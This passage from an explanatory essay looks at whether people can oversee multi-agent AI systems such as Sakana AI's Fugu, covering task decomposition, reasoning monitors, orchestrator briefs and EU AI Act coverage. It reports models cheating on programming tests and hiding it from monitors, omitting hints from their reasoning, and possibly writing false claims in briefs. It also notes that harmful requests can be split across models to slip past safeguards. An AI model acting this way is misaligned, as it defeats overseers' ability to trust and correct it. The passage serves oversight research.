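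Separate components don't guarantee understandable steps. Stuhlmüller and Byun describe MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind with three neural networks. One represents the position, one predicts how it will change, and one estimates its value and the best next moves. The networks learned together from the results of games, so the one that predicts changes doesn't have to model the game in a way a person would recognise, as long as the three together choose good moves.

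A developer might start with components that each have a clear job, then train them all to improve one overall score. The components could then gradually stop meaning anything by themselves. Stuhlmüller and Byun expected developers to face strong pressure to train this way, because it almost always improves the overall score. The later experience of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, supports them. In January 2025 it reported that it had tried rewarding individual steps for its reasoning model R1, but dropped the method partly because steps were hard to define and judge. It relied mainly on rewards for final answers.

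### Bounded services and human-like reasoning

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute described an economy of separate parts, which he called Comprehensive AI Services. Companies would build many services, each with a limited task, budget and running time. One service might design a bridge and another might check the design for flaws. Together the services could do everything a general agent could, including developing new services, but none would need long-term goals of its own.

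The proposal assumes that firms will keep the services bounded even when a single agent with wider powers would be faster or cheaper. Anthropic's recent advice to replace specialist workers with one agent suggests that convenience can lead firms to choose the single agent instead. Drexler also argued that services with different training and tasks could check one another without much risk of collusion. But models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer, which weakens that argument even when they don't collude. Stuhlmüller and Byun place his proposal between their two approaches, because each service has a clear role but may have learned its job from results alone.

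The company Conjecture focused more on how each part reasons. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposes systems that imitate human reasoning, with as little unexplained computation as possible between the steps. People could then predict what such a system can't do, much as they know roughly what a human accountant can't do. Conjecture assumes that human-like steps are enough for difficult work, and that developers can tell whether a system follows those steps or only produces text that looks as if it does. The proposal outlined a research direction and did not include a working system.

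### Can people judge the steps?

Ought tested the central assumption with people instead of AI models. In late 2018 it had programmers solve mathematical puzzles in relay. Each programmer worked for ten minutes, then handed the code and notes to someone who hadn't seen the problem. The teams solved some puzzles, but less efficiently than one person working alone. Some programmers needed nearly all their ten minutes to read the notes. Progress was easier when the previous programmer had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

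A second experiment tested whether people could check work in pieces. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) had an expert read a film review and make a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, true or not, from smaller claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold, without reading the review or the rest of the argument. The system accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

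| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims and quotations, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about 51% of the time, so the stepwise method's verdicts were somewhat informative. The method rejected nearly all the false claims, but also more than half of the true ones. It rejected so many true claims partly because every step had to pass. The divided arguments had 4.2 steps on average, and if judges recognised each sound step 90% of the time, about 64% of sound arguments would pass.

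The 69% accuracy also depends on settings that Ought chose after seeing the results. Under two other settings, accuracy was 59% and 55%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. The difference between the last two rows is too small to show that dividing the argument further helped.

One mistake involved the false claim that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which the reviewer meant as insults to immature adults. Details elsewhere in the review made their age clear (one character was a college graduate), but no short quotation contained enough of them to refute the claim. Under one setting, the judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. Someone who sees only one piece will often have trouble noticing that something is missing. A checker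 who reads one clause of a contract has the same problem if an amendment in another file redefines a term.

An early experiment with language models gave similar results. EleutherAI, a research group, had GPT-3 evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. With one level of nesting, it got 66% right when it worked in steps and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels, the figures were 17% and 2%. Dividing the problem helped at every depth, but more steps still meant more chances to fail. That pattern still matters, although current models are far better at arithmetic.

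*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to summarise passages of a novel, then to summarise the summaries until one remained. People could judge each step by reading a few pages instead of the whole book. The final summaries were mostly sensible, but only about 5% matched the quality of human-written ones. This method can miss a theme that runs through a whole novel if the theme doesn't look important in any single passage.

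It is unknown how much of the world's work can be divided like this. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) calls this an open problem, though the research group believes that most economically valuable tasks can be divided into parts that need little shared context. That may be true for getting the work done, but oversight also requires that a person be able to tell whether each part is right and whether the parts together answer the question.

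A large tree also creates a risk that a single worker doesn't. Orchestrators at each level choose which findings to pass on. If they favor convincing answers over dull ones, the answers that reach the top will be unusually convincing, whether or not they are true. This can happen even if every worker is honest.

### What a reader can learn from the record

Nobody will read all of a large trace. The 400 contracts alone contain four million words, which would take a person about 267 hours to read at 250 words a minute. Developers therefore use a monitor, a model that searches other models' output for signs of misbehaviour.

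Most measurements of monitors concern the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making tests end early. In one comparison, a monitor that read the model's reasoning caught 95% of the cheating runs, while one that saw only its actions caught 60%. But when the researchers penalised the model for reasoning that looked like cheating, it eventually learned to cheat without mentioning it in its reasoning.

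Written reasoning can also leave things out even when nobody has penalised it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints to test questions and examined the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later and larger set of tests from OpenAI, found that monitoring a model's reasoning was usually much more effective than monitoring its actions alone, and that longer reasoning was easier to monitor.

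Messages between components have one advantage over a model's written reasoning, which may omit whatever produced its answer. A worker that starts with an empty context and no shared files receives only its standing instructions and its brief, so an auditor who reads both has seen everything the worker was given. If the brief doesn't mention renewal clauses, the auditor knows that the orchestrator didn't tell the worker about them. Auditors have no comparable way to check what one stage of a single model's thinking passes to the next.

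However, the brief doesn't show why the orchestrator wrote it, and even a complete record can be hard to interpret. In the October 2026 tests of failure attribution, even the best models often missed the step that caused the failure, although they had the whole log. Those models were looking for unintentional mistakes in runs already known to have failed. It is probably harder to find deliberate deception in a run that appears to have succeeded.

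### Why a trained orchestrator might write poor briefs

A programmer who writes the briefs can choose to make them clear. When a trained orchestrator writes them, the wording depends partly on the reward used in training. Sakana AI trained Fugu Ultra with the Conductor's reward, which depends only on the plan's format and the final answer. A brief that explains its purpose therefore gets no more reward than a cryptic one that produces the same answer.

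Sakana AI also left out a common safeguard called a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as a model's output drifts from the original model's. Developers mostly use it to keep training stable, but it also discourages a model from developing an odd style of writing, so the orchestrator's language is freer to change without it.

This gives the orchestrator no incentive to be clear to people, though that isn't the same as an incentive to hide things. There is also a practical limit, for now, on how strange its briefs can become, because Fugu Ultra's workers include commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, which weren't trained with the orchestrator and respond best to ordinary language. A private code would probably get worse answers from them. This limit would weaken if one company trained the orchestrator and the workers together.

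The honesty of a brief is less protected than its clarity. Suppose workers check an answer more carefully when the brief claims that an expert has already found an error in it. Training would then favour that claim even when no expert had looked. An auditor would understand the false claim but might assume that the orchestrator had learned it earlier in the run.

The standard version of Fugu has no briefs to read, because its router scores the workers without writing any text. Even the developer can inspect only the scores and the numbers behind them.

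Some experimental systems remove text from the messages as well. In *Cache-to-Cache* (2025), one model passes its stored internal state to another through a small trained network. The researchers report accuracy about 3 to 5 percentage points higher than with text messages, in roughly half the time. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), several agents share internal states as they work and write text only at the end, which cut output tokens by 71% to 84%. People can't read these messages, and a monitor would have to translate them first.

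These methods need access to the inside of each model. As Sakana AI points out, this means they generally can't be used in systems built from other companies' models, which a customer can reach only by sending text. The components of such systems will probably keep communicating in words for some time. A company that owns all its components can choose between these methods and text, which people can read but which is slower.

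### What a Fugu customer can see

A system such as Fugu can keep detailed records and still reveal little to its users. Sakana AI says on its product page that information about which models handled a customer's request is proprietary and "not exposed by design".

The table combines that page with the API documentation, Sakana AI's *Models*.

| What a customer can do | Fugu | Fugu Ultra | Fugu Max |
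|---|---|---|---|
| See which models worked on a request | No | No | No |
| Exclude a model | Yes | No | No |
| Choose a fixed version | None listed | v1.0, v1.1 or v2.0 | v1.0 |
| See the tokens used for orchestration | No separate field listed | Yes, as totals | No separate field listed |
| See the total tokens and cost of a request | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fugu Ultra users must accept the whole pool of models, except for enterprise customers, who can ask for a special arrangement. For version 2.0, Sakana AI names three models that are not in the pool (Claude Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra), but neither page lists the models that are. A firm barred from sending personal data to a certain provider can use the standard Fugu and exclude that provider's models, but it can't confirm from these pages that Fugu Ultra would comply with that restriction.

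Customers have little control over the hidden part of the work. According to the documentation, a customer's limit on output tokens applies only to Fugu Ultra's final reply. The orchestrator has its own maximum, and the customer pays for the orchestration tokens. The service also accepts but ignores a "seed", a number that normally makes a model's random choices easier to repeat. A customer who wants to know whether a strange answer came from an unlucky choice of worker can run the request again, but can't repeat the first run or see whether the second used the same models.

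The customer does see some actions. When a worker calls one of the customer's own tools, such as a file editor, the request must go through the customer's software, which can log or refuse it. The log shows what happened but not which model made the request, though Sakana AI has that information. According to its technical report, the system must record which worker made each tool call so that it can send the result back to the right one. The system also keeps each plan's subtasks, chosen models and access lists, at least while it is working with the user.

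The blog post *Fugu* (June 2026) distinguishes explaining an orchestrator's choices from recording them. Nobody can fully explain why a trained orchestrator chose one model over another, and the same is true of many human managers' decisions, but an ordinary firm still records who got which assignment. Fugu's plan is a similar record that a program can read, and Sakana AI could show it to customers without having to interpret the neural network. The company has a commercial reason not to, since competitors could learn from thousands of plans how its orchestrator works. It could partly address this by naming the models used but withholding their instructions, or by showing full traces only to an auditor.

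A customer who wants to see everything can instead prompt a language model to act as the orchestrator. The same blog post reports a comparison from the Conductor paper's appendix. The trained Conductor averaged 75.7, compared with 71.6 for Gemini and 70.1 for GPT-5 as prompted orchestrators. Most of the difference came from programming. On competition maths, the Conductor and GPT-5 both scored 93.3. So on some tasks, a firm might keep its own complete records with almost no loss of accuracy.

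The models in a pool may not be equally trustworthy, so it matters which one did the work. Suppose one model cheats on 1% of its tasks, for example by faking a test result, and another cheats on 60%. An orchestrator that sent 90% of tasks to the first model and 10% to the second would return cheated work on 6.9% of tasks (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60%). That is almost seven times the first model's rate, and a customer who saw only the final answers couldn't tell which model had cheated. Fugu's customers can't check whether their own requests are divided like this.

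### Why testing the parts is not enough

Suppose a firm lets its workers publish total penalties across supplier contracts, but never the penalty in any one contract. One worker publishes the total for all 23 suppliers, and another publishes the total for the 22 based in Europe. Both obey the rule, but anyone can subtract one total from the other to learn the remaining supplier's penalty. Testing either worker alone would find nothing wrong, because the leak requires both totals. Similarly, someone could split a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces and send them to separate models.

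Tests of single models can also make a system look less safe than it is. Prompt injections often worked on unprotected GPT-4.1, but the same attacks failed once Multi-CaMeL controlled every message and tool call. A system's safety therefore depends on its connections as well as its models, and a tester has to examine both.

Testing every arrangement is impossible once a model designs the connections. In a Fugu Ultra plan, each step has one worker, and that worker may see any selection of the earlier answers. With *m* workers and *n* steps, the number of possible arrangements is

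*m*<sup>*n*</sup> × 2<sup>*n*(*n*−1)/2</sup>.

The first factor counts the ways to assign workers to steps. The second counts the possible access lists, because there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of an earlier and a later step, and each pair is either connected or not. Three workers and five steps give 243 × 1,024 = 248,832 arrangements, before counting the briefs the orchestrator could write. Testers can only sample the plans the orchestrator produces, and they need to see those plans to know what their sample covered.

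Test results also go out of date. Sakana AI expects to spend about two weeks training and evaluating updated versions of Fugu whenever a new frontier model comes out. Fugu Ultra has fixed version numbers, so an outside tester can state which version a result applies to. The documentation lists no version number for the standard Fugu, so a customer may not know whether last month's test results still apply.

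The most extreme version of this problem is a general AI that nobody builds as one system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a "patchwork AGI", in which many agents with different skills and tools, none of them generally capable, could together do most of what a general AI would do. One agent might find financial documents, another extract the figures and a third write the analysis, each buying the others' services as needed. No single developer would have trained or tested the whole system.

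Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping such agents inside controlled markets, with identities, reputations, records of transactions and limits on what can pass in or out. They present the hypothesis and a framework for dealing with it, but no experiments that show how likely it is. Teams of agents seem to have progressed slowly so far, since even Fugu Ultra was only slightly ahead of the best single models. But the researchers identify a real gap, because a safety test usually begins with one developer's model, and a patchwork has no obvious owner to run the test.

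### Rules for models and rules for systems

Many rules for advanced AI start from the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The model's developer must then test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

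A small orchestrator falls far below that line. According to the blog post *Fugu*, the Conductor started from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model that its makers trained on about 18 trillion tokens. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is about

6 × (7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (18 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 8 × 10<sup>23</sup>,

or less than a tenth of the threshold. Teaching the model to orchestrate added very little. The researchers used two H100 chips, each capable of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Even a full week at top speed would come to only 1.2 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, not counting the workers' calls.

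Large worker models may exceed the threshold for training computation themselves, and their developers then have duties for each one. But the threshold doesn't account for what combining the models adds. Sakana AI describes orchestration as a way to improve performance without using more computation for training, and a training threshold can't measure that kind of improvement. The improvement is still small for Fugu, so the threshold doesn't miss much yet. It would miss more if orchestrators became better at combining models, or if a model below the threshold could direct many specialised ones.

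Other provisions of the AI Act come closer to covering the whole system. The Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is a component, and it becomes part of an AI system when a developer adds other components, such as a user interface. A general-purpose AI system is built on a general-purpose model and can serve many purposes. By those definitions, Fugu's orchestrator and its workers are probably models, and the service that connects them is probably a system, even though Sakana AI sells it as one model.

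The EU AI Act's duties for systemic risk apply to models. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include the model's autonomy and the tools it can use. The Act doesn't mention orchestrators, but the Commission could perhaps interpret an orchestrator's tools to include its workers.

The strictest duties depend on what a system is used for. A system that ranks job applicants or decides who gets credit generally counts as high-risk. It must record events automatically and allow people to oversee it, however many models it contains. The contracts system would probably not count as high-risk, although a mistake could cost the firm a million euros.

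Hidden routing would be a serious obstacle for a high-risk system. A company that built a hiring tool on Fugu Ultra would have to explain and log how the tool works, but Sakana AI would hold the most important part of the log. The Act partly addresses this by requiring suppliers of components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the builder needs. Such an agreement could give the builder the plans and the names of the models. European firms can't yet try this with Fugu, because Sakana AI doesn't offer the service in the EU while it works on complying with EU rules.
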